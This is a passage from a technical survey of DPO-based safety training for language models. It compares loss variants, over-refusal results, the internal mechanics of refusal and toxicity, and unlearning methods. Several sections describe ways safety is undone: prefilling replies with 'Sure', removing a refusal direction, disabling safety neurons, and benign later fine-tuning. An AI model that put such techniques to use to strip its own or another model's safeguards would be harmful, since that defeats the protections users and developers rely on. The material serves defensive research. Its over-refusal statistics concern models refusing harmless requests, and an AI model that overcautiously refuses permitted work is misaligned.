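| DPO | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| IPO | 25 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| DOOR | 53.9 | 49.1 | 36.0 | 60.1 |
| Suan | 9.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

Under both DOOR and Suan, outcome A, in which the safe reply became more likely, is better than outcome B, in which it became far less likely. Under DOOR, B is also worse than no training.

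Suan's formula can work poorly when the replies differ in length. A long program usually has a much lower total log-probability than a short refusal, even in a model that readily writes such programs. If a 40-token refusal has a log-probability of −20 and a 500-token program −150, the first term is practically zero from the start and the model learns almost nothing from the pair. DPO avoids this because it compares each reply's log-probability with its own starting value. A developer using Suan should match the replies' lengths or check whether the code adjusts for them.

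Cherednichenko and Klypa tested Suan on eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Falcon, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Yi, DeepSeek and OLMo families. They trained each model with SFT on Alpaca, followed by one epoch of preference training on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows averages over the eight models.

| Training | HarmBench attack success | SORRY-Bench attack success | XSTest harmless refusals | OR-Bench harmless refusals | AlpacaEval score (1–5) | MMLU |
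|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.6% | 39.3% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 | 59.0% |
| DPO | 4.8% | 4.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 | 54.6% |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 4.3% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 | 49.9% |
| IPO | 26.3% | 29.9% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.30 | 58.3% |
| Suan | 11.6% | 10.1% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 | 57.7% |

Every model refused far fewer harmless requests when trained with Suan than with DPO, and its replies stayed helpful. Suan was also much safer than IPO at about the same level of over-refusal. But its attack success rate was higher than DPO's in 31 of the 32 comparisons across eight models and four safety tests. Cherednichenko and Klypa claim "superior safety alignment", which is true only if the term includes helpfulness and willingness to answer. For a product in which a single harmful reply could be very serious, more than doubling the attack success rate may outweigh these benefits.

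The comparison also favored Suan because the baselines used the default settings from their original papers, while Suan's τ and β came from tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Those tests included AlpacaEval and XSTest, which also appear in the final results. All runs used LoRA with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. LoRA usually tolerates higher rates than full updates, but this rate is 200 times Bilibili's and may have changed the DPO models more than usual.

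In a separate comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, Cherednichenko and Klypa varied β for DPO, SafeDPO and Suan. Raising β moved Suan steadily closer to the reference model but had no such predictable effect on the other two. Suan also gave more helpful replies and refused fewer harmless requests at every value tested. However, runs with equal β aren't equivalent, because β multiplies a separate penalty in Suan but scales the whole margin in DPO. The result, which comes from one model, mainly suggests that Suan's β is easier to adjust.

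### Uneven learning from pairs

DPO gives the two replies in a pair equal weight. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* that this causes overfitting when a model "comprehends" one reply better than the other. They measure comprehension by estimating mutual information, which they calculate as the drop in the model's uncertainty about the next token when it is given the request, averaged over the reply. A high value means that the request makes the reply much more predictable, which isn't quite the same as the model understanding the reply.

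Their method, B-DPO, changes the margin to

m = β × (λ_s × d_s − λ_h × d_h)

λ_s = 2 × I_h^α / (I_s^α + I_h^α) and λ_h = 2 × I_s^α / (I_s^α + I_h^α)

where I_s and I_h are the mutual information values of the safe and harmful replies. The reply with the higher value gets the lower weight. For example, if I_s is 0.4 and I_h is 0.2, then with α = 1.5 the safe reply's weight is 0.52 and the harmful reply's is 1.48. A further factor restores the overall strength of the update to that of plain DPO.

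Zhao and colleagues found that, for harmful requests, the safe replies tended to have higher mutual information than the harmful ones. In that case, B-DPO weakens the push toward the safe reply and strengthens the push against the harmful one, the opposite of what DOOR and an added SFT term do. This could make displacement worse, so a developer who tries B-DPO should watch the safe reply's log-probability especially closely.

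The experiments used 10,000 safe and 10,000 unsafe requests from PKU-SafeRLHF. On StrongREJECT, B-DPO raised the share of safe replies from 84.0% with DPO to 92.0% for Qwen2-7B, from 78.9% to 85.6% for Vicuna-7B, and from 70.3% to 73.5% for Mistral-7B. SafeDPO scored between DPO and B-DPO for all three models. B-DPO also did better than DPO against PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, but by only one to four of 50 requests. Training with B-DPO took 1.9 hours instead of 1.5 because the program first had to estimate the mutual information.

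It is less clear why B-DPO works. On Qwen, adding only the weights raised DPO's StrongREJECT result by 1.3 points, and adding only the overall scaling factor raised it by 2.6. Using both raised it by eight, more than the two separate gains combined. Zhao and colleagues also compared values of α on StrongREJECT with Qwen. They used only the unsafe requests from XSTest, so their XSTest results don't measure over-refusal.

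Their preliminary experiment may be more useful to someone running plain DPO, because it improved safety by choosing better pairs, without a new loss. They divided the pairs into two halves, one with similar mutual information for the two replies and one with a larger difference, and trained a model on each. The half with the larger difference produced wider margins, but the half with similar mutual information produced a safer Mistral model, by 1.3 points on StrongREJECT and 4 on XSTest. Qwen showed a similar pattern.

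CompassDPO addresses a different imbalance, between pairs. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, found that as DPO training continued, a small share of the pairs in each batch came to dominate the update. Some of those pairs may have the wrong label. For each pair, their method mixes the usual loss with the loss for the opposite preference:

L = (1 − w) × (−ln σ(m)) + w × (−ln σ(−m))

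Most pairs have w = 0. After the first 30% of training, the pairs with the most negative margins get a positive w, up to an average of 0.3 per batch. The method also moves unusually high losses in each batch part of the way down toward a threshold, so that hard pairs still affect training but don't dominate it.

In CompassDPO, the net push toward the preferred reply is σ(−m) − w, where m is the margin. At a margin of −2, the push is 0.88 in plain DPO (w = 0), 0.38 with w = 0.5 and −0.12 with w = 1. With w = 1, training therefore favors the reply that the annotators rejected. This corrects for the mistake if they chose the wrong reply, but if they rightly preferred a refusal to ransomware and the model is just slow to learn the pair, it trains the model toward ransomware. The published rule allows w to reach 1, so CompassDPO is poorly suited to a small set of pairs that people have already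 checked.

It did well on PKU-SafeRLHF, where some labels are doubtful. The next table gives attack success rates averaged over four other test sets and two judges. Dr. DPO is an earlier version of DPO designed to tolerate unreliable preferences.

| Model | DPO | IPO | Dr. DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22.9% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 14.0% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

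CompassDPO improves greatly on DPO, but Dr. DPO achieves nearly all of the same improvement. CompassDPO's advantage over Dr. DPO is clearer when labels are deliberately corrupted. When Liu and colleagues reversed 30% of the training pairs for Pythia-2.8B, the attack success rate measured by one judge rose from 17.0% to 32.0% for Dr. DPO and from 13.0% to 22.1% for CompassDPO.

Over-refusal could explain some of these very low rates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CompassDPO doesn't specifically target over-refusal, and they suggest combining the method with data or losses that better cover harmless but difficult requests.

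### Choosing a version

The rows of the following table come from different experiments, so they don't rank the methods.

| Version | Data needed beyond ordinary pairs | Added cost | Reported gain | Reported loss or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO | A safety label for each reply | Almost none | About 2 points more safe replies than DPO on StrongREJECT | Weaker than DPO against suffix attacks in the B-DPO experiments; large loss of helpfulness in the Suan experiments |
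| Constrained DPO | Reward and cost scores | Two scoring models | Ranks replies by helpfulness and harm together | Depends on the price set for harm |
| SACPO | Helpfulness and safety preferences | A second training stage | Safer than SFT | Some loss of helpfulness |
| BSO | A safety label for each reply | Tuning two settings | Safer and more helpful than SafeDPO on two small models | Collapse at high settings |
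| DOOR | Starts of harmful replies, harmless examples | More data preparation | Lower attack success, especially with prefilling | Needs harmless examples to protect general abilities |
| W-DOOR | As for DOOR | A second model for the token weights | Further resistance to attacks | May favor stock refusal words |
| IPO | None | Almost none | 4% refusals on OR-Bench, against 32% for DPO | 26% attack success on HarmBench, against 5% for DPO |
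| Suan | None | Tuning two settings | 4% refusals on OR-Bench, against 32% for DPO | 12% attack success on HarmBench, against 5% for DPO |
| B-DPO | None | About a quarter more computing time | 3 to 8 points more safe replies than DPO on StrongREJECT | Unknown effect on over-refusal |
| CompassDPO | None | Extra calculations in each batch | 2% attack success for Llama-3-8B, against 23% for DPO | May reverse correct labels and doesn't target over-refusal |

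The figures for BSO, DOOR, W-DOOR, Suan, B-DPO and CompassDPO all come from the teams that designed them. SafeDPO and IPO also appear as baselines in other teams' work, with conflicting results. For all three models in the B-DPO experiments, SafeDPO did slightly better than DPO on StrongREJECT but worse against GCG, a suffix attack, and worse on average across the four safety tests. SafeDPO changed general ability little in those experiments, but in Cherednichenko and Klypa's it cut the average AlpacaEval score from 4.31 to 3.15. IPO was about as safe as DPO in the CompassDPO experiments but much less safe in the Suan experiments. A method's ranking evidently depends heavily on the starting model and the settings.

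Even plain DPO gave very different results on the same dataset. In the CompassDPO experiments, Llama-3-8B still had an attack success rate on HarmBench of 41.0% after DPO according to one judge and 28.5% according to another. In the Suan experiments, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B after DPO was 3.2%. Liu and colleagues preferred whichever reply the annotators had marked as safer, so some preferred replies may have been unsafe. Cherednichenko and Klypa built their pairs from the separate safe and unsafe labels. The studies also differ in SFT, learning rate and judges, so the choice of pairs may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is larger than most of the reported improvements of new losses over DPO.

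Plain DPO with better data is therefore the sensible first choice for a developer who can check the pairs and add closely matched harmless requests. The Suan experiments trained all methods on the same pairs, so they don't show whether adding pairs for matched harmless requests would have reduced DPO's over-refusal as much as the new loss did.

A different loss is worth trying when a specific fault remains after the data has been improved. If the model continues harmful answers it has begun, the developer should add partial answers to the data and then try DOOR. Suan is reasonable to try if over-refusal persists and the developer can accept a somewhat higher rate of harmful replies. CompassDPO or Dr. DPO suits a large dataset whose labels nobody has time to check, and SafeDPO's swap suits a dataset labelled for helpfulness. In each case, the developer should give plain DPO as many tuning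 runs as the new method and choose the settings for both using requests that aren't in the final test.

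## What the training changes inside the model, and how long it lasts

All the tests described so far measure only a model's replies. Researchers have compared models' parameters and internal calculations before and after DPO. These comparisons help explain why safety training works and why later training can undo it. The two most detailed ones concern toxic language, such as insults and swearing, rather than hazardous instructions.

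### Weights that barely change

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer adds something to the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model finally calculates the probabilities of the next token. Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons. Each neuron has two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. From the hidden state x it calculates an activation

m = g(x · k)

and adds m × v to the hidden state. The function g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small numbers near or below zero. The key therefore determines when the neuron responds, and the value determines which tokens it makes more likely.

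Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for neurons that promote toxic text in GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden state, on about 560,000 online comments labelled by people as toxic or not. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. The vectors they inspected mostly raised the probability of swear words and insults. Subtracting just one of these vectors from the last hidden state cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors help to cause toxic text.

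The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 pairs built from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred text was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the dispreferred text was a continuation steered toward toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

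DPO hardly changed the model's parameters. Every weight vector, including the toxic ones, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means the same direction. But the toxic neurons became less active. Suppose x · k is 2 for one of these neurons. In GPT-2 its activation is then about 1.95, and it adds almost twice its value vector to the hidden state. If DPO shifts the hidden state so that x · k is −0.5, the activation is about −0.15 and the neuron contributes very little, even though its key and value haven't changed.

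The shift comes from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of those neurons have slightly negative activations on these prompts, so when training moves a neuron's value vector a little in one direction, its contribution moves in the opposite direction. Thousands of these small changes add up. To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues made a few toxic neurons activate more easily. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458 while the model's general language quality stayed the same, which showed that DPO had left the means of producing toxic text in place and trained the model to bypass it.

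### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this account on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They used the same preference pairs and test prompts but a different toxicity classifier, so their GPT-2 scores differ from the earlier ones.

They mainly used activation patching. They ran the original model with the activations of chosen neurons set to their average values after DPO, and changed nothing else. If those neurons account for the whole effect of DPO, the toxicity score should fall as far as it does in the DPO model. If it falls only a quarter as far, they account for about a quarter of the effect.

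| Model | Original score | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | All four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction. The choice of 256 is somewhat arbitrary, and that is 0.26% of GPT-2's neurons but only about 0.06% of Llama's, so the differences between models are less informative than the low percentages overall.

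The rest of the effect came from small shifts across the whole network. A neuron's value vector can point toward toxic text or away from it, and its activation before DPO can be positive or negative. This gives four groups of neurons that can reduce toxicity. The last two columns show how the neurons that reduced toxicity divide among these groups.

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change after DPO | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-2 medium |
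|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward toxic text | Positive | Falls | 25.4% | 6.9% |
| Toward toxic text | Negative | Becomes more negative | 24.4% | 39.1% |
| Away from toxic text | Positive | Rises | 24.6% | 3.2% |
| Away from toxic text | Negative | Rises toward zero | 25.5% | 50.9% |

Patching all four groups of neurons matched or came close to DPO's toxicity reduction in two models and exceeded it in the other two. The comparison favors patching, because the groups contain only neurons that moved away from toxicity during DPO, which are 52% to 58% of all neurons. Patching left out the rest, which moved slightly toward toxicity.

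A second experiment avoids this circularity by using nothing from the DPO models. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons in the original models by 1%, in the direction the probe indicated. Toxicity fell at least as far as with DPO in all four models, though a measure of text quality also dropped slightly. Many tiny shifts can evidently reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

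Both papers suggest that the weights barely move because of the penalty for departing from the reference model, but neither establishes this. In practice, β, which sets the strength of that penalty, only loosely limits drift. A short run with a low learning rate would also keep the weights close to their starting values.

### From swear words to hazardous instructions

These experiments involved no refusals or harmful requests. The models continued pieces of text, and the preferred continuation was a polite one. A single vector can promote a swear word, but writing a working ransomware program requires using many pieces of knowledge in the right order, and that ability is unlikely to be contained in 256 neurons.

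The results show that DPO can change a model's behaviour a great deal while leaving almost all of its weights nearly the same. A model trained to refuse ransomware requests therefore probably still has most of the knowledge it would need to answer them. The small weight changes don't prove this, since small changes were enough to alter GPT-2's output substantially. Testing it requires trying to recover the knowledge from the trained model, which researchers have done for both DPO and unlearning.

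### The first few tokens of a reply

Safety training may also change a reply less than it appears to. Qi and colleagues found that it mainly alters the probabilities of the first few tokens, according to summaries by Yang and colleagues and by Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (*When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, 2026). An opening such as "I can't" makes the rest of a refusal likely, but if the reply opens with "Sure", the model may continue much as it would have before safety training.

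The DPO loss allows for this shortcut. Suppose the safe reply opens with "I" and the harmful reply with "Sure", and the model at first gives each word a probability of 0.5. Training changes these to 0.99 and 0.0001 and leaves every later token alone. The relative change is then

ln(0.99/0.5) − ln(0.0001/0.5) ≈ 9.2

With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.92 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.335. More than half of the possible reduction came from one word. An attacker who supplies the word "Sure" would get the same ransomware as before training.

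Chat models rely on a few stock openings when they reply to harmful instructions. Zhang and colleagues gave two models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening began about 1% of replies to the harmless instructions and more than 20% of replies to the harmful ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began half of its replies to harmful instructions by saying it could not provide information.

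DOOR addresses this weakness by training on examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer. When Zhang and colleagues combined a related method from Qi and colleagues with stock refusals in SFT, harmful replies fell from 24% to 16% for Mistral-7B but rose from 42% to 77% for Llama-3-8B. A developer who adds such examples should therefore check that the model still replies safely to plain harmful requests.

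### A direction that partly controls refusal

Another line of research looks at the hidden states that come before a refusal. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's hidden states controls whether it refuses, and several later papers build on their method. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, calculate the direction as a difference between two averages:

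d = (average hidden state for harmful requests) − (average hidden state for harmless requests)

The training set had 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. The vector d is the average hidden state for the harmful requests minus the average for the harmless ones. If hidden states were two numbers long, with averages of (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, d would be (2, 0). Adding d to the hidden state while the model writes makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting d makes it comply with harmful ones. Because the intervention changes the behaviour in both directions, d affects whether the model refuses, as well as indicating that it is about to.

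The direction doesn't fully explain refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), a model steered against it still refused 20% of harmful requests, down from 68%. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused also looked more like the requests it answered than the harmful ones it refused. Over-refusal may therefore have a partly different cause, and weakening this direction might not fix it.

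The refusal direction is also not unique. Cheng and colleagues used three methods to find steering vectors, which had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 but acted through nearly the same parts of the model. In each of three models, about 10% of the connections in the later layers could recover 85% of the steering effect, and the connections that two methods relied on overlapped by roughly 90% or more. Refusal seems to depend on a limited set of connections that different signals can trigger.

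These chat models had gone through several kinds of training, so the experiments don't show that DPO created the direction. The models may have learned some of the underlying distinction between harmful and harmless requests during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of Llama-3-8B and separated the two kinds of request with about 99.7% accuracy, both before safety training and after two kinds of it. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so the classifiers may have picked up on style. If the result holds up, safety training mostly teaches the model to reply differently to requests it can already tell apart.

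### Spreading safety over more neurons

If refusal depends on a few parts of the model, damaging those parts could remove it. Earlier studies found that disabling a small percentage of neurons can undo much of a model's safety training with little effect on its other abilities. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can change its parameters.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, use DPO to make models less dependent on those neurons. They first compare activations on closely matched harmful and harmless requests to find the neurons that respond most differently. During DPO, they switch these neurons off in stages, starting with the most important, so the model has to learn to prefer the safe reply using its other neurons. At the end, they switch them all back on.

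The researchers trained the models on 1,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 1,000 harmless examples. They then searched each model for safety neurons again and disabled the ones they found. The table gives average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, counting only the worst reply to each request over five rounds. It also gives the average success rate of ten kinds of reworded request from SORRY-Bench, which involve no access to the model's parameters.

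| Model | Harmfulness with neurons disabled, before | After | Reworded requests, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 41.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 48.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 53.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 68.8% | 27.2% |

The models also resisted removal of the refusal direction much better. Disabling three times as many neurons raised no model's harmfulness score above 0.39.

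For Gemma, DPO on the same data without switching off any neurons lowered the harmfulness score from 0.71 to 0.52, and switching off random neurons gave 0.50. The full method lowered it to 0.23, so choosing the right neurons accounts for much of the reduction. W-DOOR lowered the score only to 0.62 on the same model and raised over-refusal from 2% to 9%.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report that their method causes almost no increase in over-refusal. But they measured this on 100 XSTest questions after training on the other 150, which are of the same types, so the result probably understates the increase. They also exclude deliberate fine-tuning against safety from their threat model and don't test whether the model stays safe after ordinary later training.

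### Safe replies after later training

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a chat model again, for example to answer questions about a company's products. This training can make the model less safe even if the data contain nothing harmful. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the wording of the safe reply affects how safe the model stays afterward.

They suspected that stock refusals are easy to learn and easy to lose because the model maps very different requests to nearly the same text. The model took about 100 training steps to learn a fixed refusal, no longer than it took to learn an unrelated sentence as the reply to every harmful request. On a small batch of harmful requests, the fixed refusal also produced a gradient about eight times as large as the one from replies written for each request. Those replies were more specific, longer and closer to the model's usual style, so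 the comparison doesn't show which of these properties made the difference.

The main SFT experiment used three base models. Each was trained on 9,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies, then on 10,000 more harmless examples. The safe replies came in three forms. The first was a stock refusal, picked at random from a list of short sentences. The second was the normal reply of a chat model from the same family. The third was a natural reply, which the chat model produced by analyzing why the request was harmful and answering on that basis. The researchers first weakened the tendency to refuse in two of the chat models so that these models wouldn't use stock phrases.

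The table shows the share of 520 AdvBench requests that drew a harmful reply. The last column is the share of non-harmful replies after the later training divided by the share before it.

| Model | Safe replies in training | Harmful after safety training | Harmful after later training | Safety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chat model's usual replies | 46.5% | 63.8% | 68% |
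| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural replies | 28.8% | 58.7% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | Stock refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | Chat model's usual replies | 18.3% | 73.2% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural replies | 10.5% | 70.1% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | Chat model's usual replies | 37.7% | 68.7% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural replies | 35.1% | 60.6% | 61% |

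Models trained on natural replies were the safest at both stages, and they kept more of their safety than models trained on stock refusals. But part of their final advantage came from starting out safer. For Qwen, harmful replies rose by 30 points after training on natural replies and by 26 after training on stock refusals, and they rose least after training on the chat model's usual replies. The stock refusals varied in wording, so varied wording alone evidently gives little protection.

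A second kind of later training, on 7,473 math problems, gave a clearer result. Llama's refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 60.6% to 16.2% when its safety training had used stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% when it had used natural replies.

Natural replies didn't reduce over-refusal. On XSTest, the Llama model refused 9.6% of harmless questions after training on natural replies and 9.2% after training on stock refusals. Kim and Kim, by contrast, found a large benefit from leaving out the refusal sentence. Natural replies may also leak harmful detail. By the stricter of two thresholds, 5.2% of the model's AdvBench replies contained specific harmful information, compared with 4.0% for stock refusals. The difference is only about six replies, but it is a reason to check longer safe replies against the specification.

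### Later training after DPO

The DPO experiment is a weaker test of the claim because neither of its two sets of preference pairs consisted of short refusals. One set was the original pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. For the other, the model wrote 50 replies to each request, a reward model scored their helpfulness r, and a cost model scored their harm c, with negative values for safe replies. The preferred reply was the safe one with the lowest product r × c, and the dispreferred reply was the most harmful one. For example, a useful redirection with r = 3 and c = −2 has a product of −6, so it would be preferred to a short refusal with r = 0.5 and c = −4, which has a product of −2.

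If none of the 50 replies was harmful, the method used a less helpful safe reply as the dispreferred one. Both replies in such a pair are safe, and in Razin and colleagues' experiments, training on pairs of refusals lowered refusal rates.

| Model | Dataset's pairs, after DPO | After later training | Natural replies, after DPO | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.1% | 75.4% | 0.2% | 71.3% |
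| Alpaca-7B | 66.3% | 86.8% | 58.1% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 48.5% | 3.5% | 45.8% |

Selecting natural, helpful replies left each model 2 to 4 points safer at the end, but only Mistral had a smaller increase in harmful replies during later training. The most important result is that this increase was large with either set of pairs. Mistral gave harmful replies to almost none of the requests after DPO, but to more than 70% of them after SFT on harmless examples.

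Another comparison better isolates the effect of the choice of safe reply. From the same sampled replies for Alpaca-7B, Zhang and colleagues used either the most likely safe replies under the model or the least likely ones as the preferred replies in DPO. After later training, the rate of harmful replies was 58.6% with the most likely safe replies, 65.8% with the least likely and 61.0% with a random choice. This supports using replies close to what the model would write anyway, though the benefit is modest. The absolute figures should be treated with caution, because the natural-reply method's rate of harmful replies right after DPO is 13.3% in this comparison but 58.1% in the main results for the same model.

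The claim that natural, helpful safe replies last longer than short refusals therefore has reasonable support for SFT but only indirect support for DPO. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. A developer risks little by preferring specific replies in the model's own style, which also did well in *More is Less*, but shouldn't rely on them to keep a model safe through later training.

### Repeating the safety tests

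When Zhang and colleagues increased the amount of later training from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, harmful replies rose slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levelled off. A somewhat larger update may therefore do much more damage than a small one of the same kind. A higher share of safety examples in the original training helped the models stay safe but made them less useful. Preference training can have the same effect as SFT. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues report in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that later DPO on entirely harmless pairs can weaken refusals of harmful requests.

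A safety result therefore applies only to the exact model that the developer tested. After every later round of SFT or preference training, and after any pruning to make the model smaller, the developer should repeat all four measures under the same conditions and compare the results with the earlier ones. Some of the harmful requests should come with a reply that already begins with a word such as "Sure", because a model that still refuses ordinary harmful requests can fail on these. Customers who can fine-tune the model need the tests too.

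## How unlearning differs from training a safe reply

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model, whereas DPO changes how the model replies. In the usual definition of unlearning, the developer divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should disappear, and a retain set, which contains everything else. Ideally, the unlearned model behaves exactly like a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone, which researchers call the retrained model. Training the retrained model usually costs too much, so most methods approximate it by fine-tuning the existing model.

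A model can meet this ideal without refusing harmful requests. Suppose a developer puts every ransomware program from the training data into the forget set. Leaving those programs out wouldn't train the model to refuse, so if a user asked the retrained model for ransomware, it would probably try to write some. It might succeed if it had learned enough from the remaining text on encryption and networks. Perfect unlearning in this sense can leave a dangerous ability in place. For hazardous subjects, developers usually want a model that can't supply the knowledge at all, whichever data it came from.

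| | DPO for safe replies | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer specifies | Which of two replies is better | Which knowledge to remove and which to keep |
| Data | Requests, each with a safe and a harmful reply | A forget set and a retain set |
| Standard of comparison | The specification for safe replies | The retrained model, or a person without the knowledge |
| Success | Safe replies to harmful requests and useful answers to harmless ones | The model can't supply the knowledge and keeps its other abilities |
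| What success leaves open | Whether the model still has the knowledge | What the model replies instead |

Some researchers also describe training a model out of bad behaviour as unlearning. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) calls this behaviour-level unlearning and treats it as a separate problem from forgetting data.

### Deriving NPO from DPO

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses ordinary training by lowering the log-probability ln π_θ(h | x) of each answer h in the forget set. A log-probability has no lower limit, and the push against the answer never weakens. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that with gradient ascent, forgetting improved briefly before the model's general abilities collapsed and it began to write gibberish.

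Their alternative, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which also supplies the second term of DOOR's loss, treats each answer in the forget set as a dispreferred reply that has no preferred partner. The DPO margin is β × (d_s − d_h), where d_s and d_h are the changes in the log-probabilities of the safe and harmful replies. NPO deletes d_s, which leaves a margin of −β × d_h. This is the margin DPO would have if the safe reply's probability never changed. With a scaling factor of 2/β, the loss is

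L = −(2/β) × ln σ(−β × d_h) = (2/β) × ln(1 + r^β)

where r = π_θ(h | x) / π_ref(h | x), and the reference model is the model before unlearning. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by the weight

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so W is 1 for any β. After the answer's log-probability has dropped by 10, W is 0.54 with β = 0.1 and 0.013 with β = 0.5. A larger β therefore weakens the updates sooner but, unlike in plain DPO, doesn't change the size of the first step. As β approaches zero, W stays near 1, so NPO becomes gradient ascent.

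The NPO loss reaches its lower limit of zero only when the answer's probability reaches zero, so the model keeps drifting, but much more slowly than under gradient ascent. For a simple two-class model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps, t, under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. Between steps 100 and 10,000, a distance proportional to t grows a hundredfold, while one proportional to ln(1 + t) roughly doubles.

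The NPO loss doesn't specify what the model should say instead of the forgotten answer. The lost probability can go to a refusal, a wrong answer, nonsense or the same information in other words. Developers usually add a retain loss, which is SFT on the retain set, to preserve the model's other answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the retain loss also improved forgetting, up to a point. They suggest that it preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the particular fact, so the model writes a fluent sentence with the wrong fact. This is close to how a retrained model would answer, but a developer who wants a refusal or a crisis contact has to train that reply separately.

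### "I don't know" as the preferred reply

DPO can also be used for unlearning, with "I don't know" as the preferred reply and the answer to be forgotten as the dispreferred reply. As in safety training, the model is trained to give a prescribed reply, but researchers judge the result by whether the model has forgotten the answer. They have mostly tested this on TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes as the de facto test bed for unlearning in language models.

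To build TOFU, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model could only have learned about them from this fine-tuning. The researchers could therefore produce the ideal unlearned model with little compute, by fine-tuning another copy of the original model on only the remaining authors.

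TOFU measures forgetting with the truth ratio:

R = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of the correct answer, reworded)

Each probability is adjusted for the answer's length. For a question about which genre an invented author writes in, the correct answer is historical fiction and a wrong one is romance. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the wrong ones an average of 0.2. R is then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, which suggests that the model knows the answer. A retrained model might give both 0.5, for an R of 1. If unlearning changes the probabilities to 0.1 for the correct answer and 0.3 for the wrong ones, R is 3, which is also different from the retrained model's R. That may be why forgetting scores under gradient ascent rose and then fell.

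The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models over all the forget questions. Its p-value is the forget quality. Above 0.05, the difference between the two models is not statistically significant. The truth ratio doesn't depend on whether the model would say "I don't know", so a model that gives this reply but still assigns the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones will score badly.

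TOFU also measures model utility, which is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. One very low score therefore lowers the result sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

In the original TOFU paper, the baseline called Preference Optimization uses SFT, not DPO. It trains the model on 100 versions of "I don't know" together with retained answers. Maini and colleagues chose this method after finding the DPO loss unstable. A "preference" baseline can therefore mean either method, which matters when comparing results from different papers.

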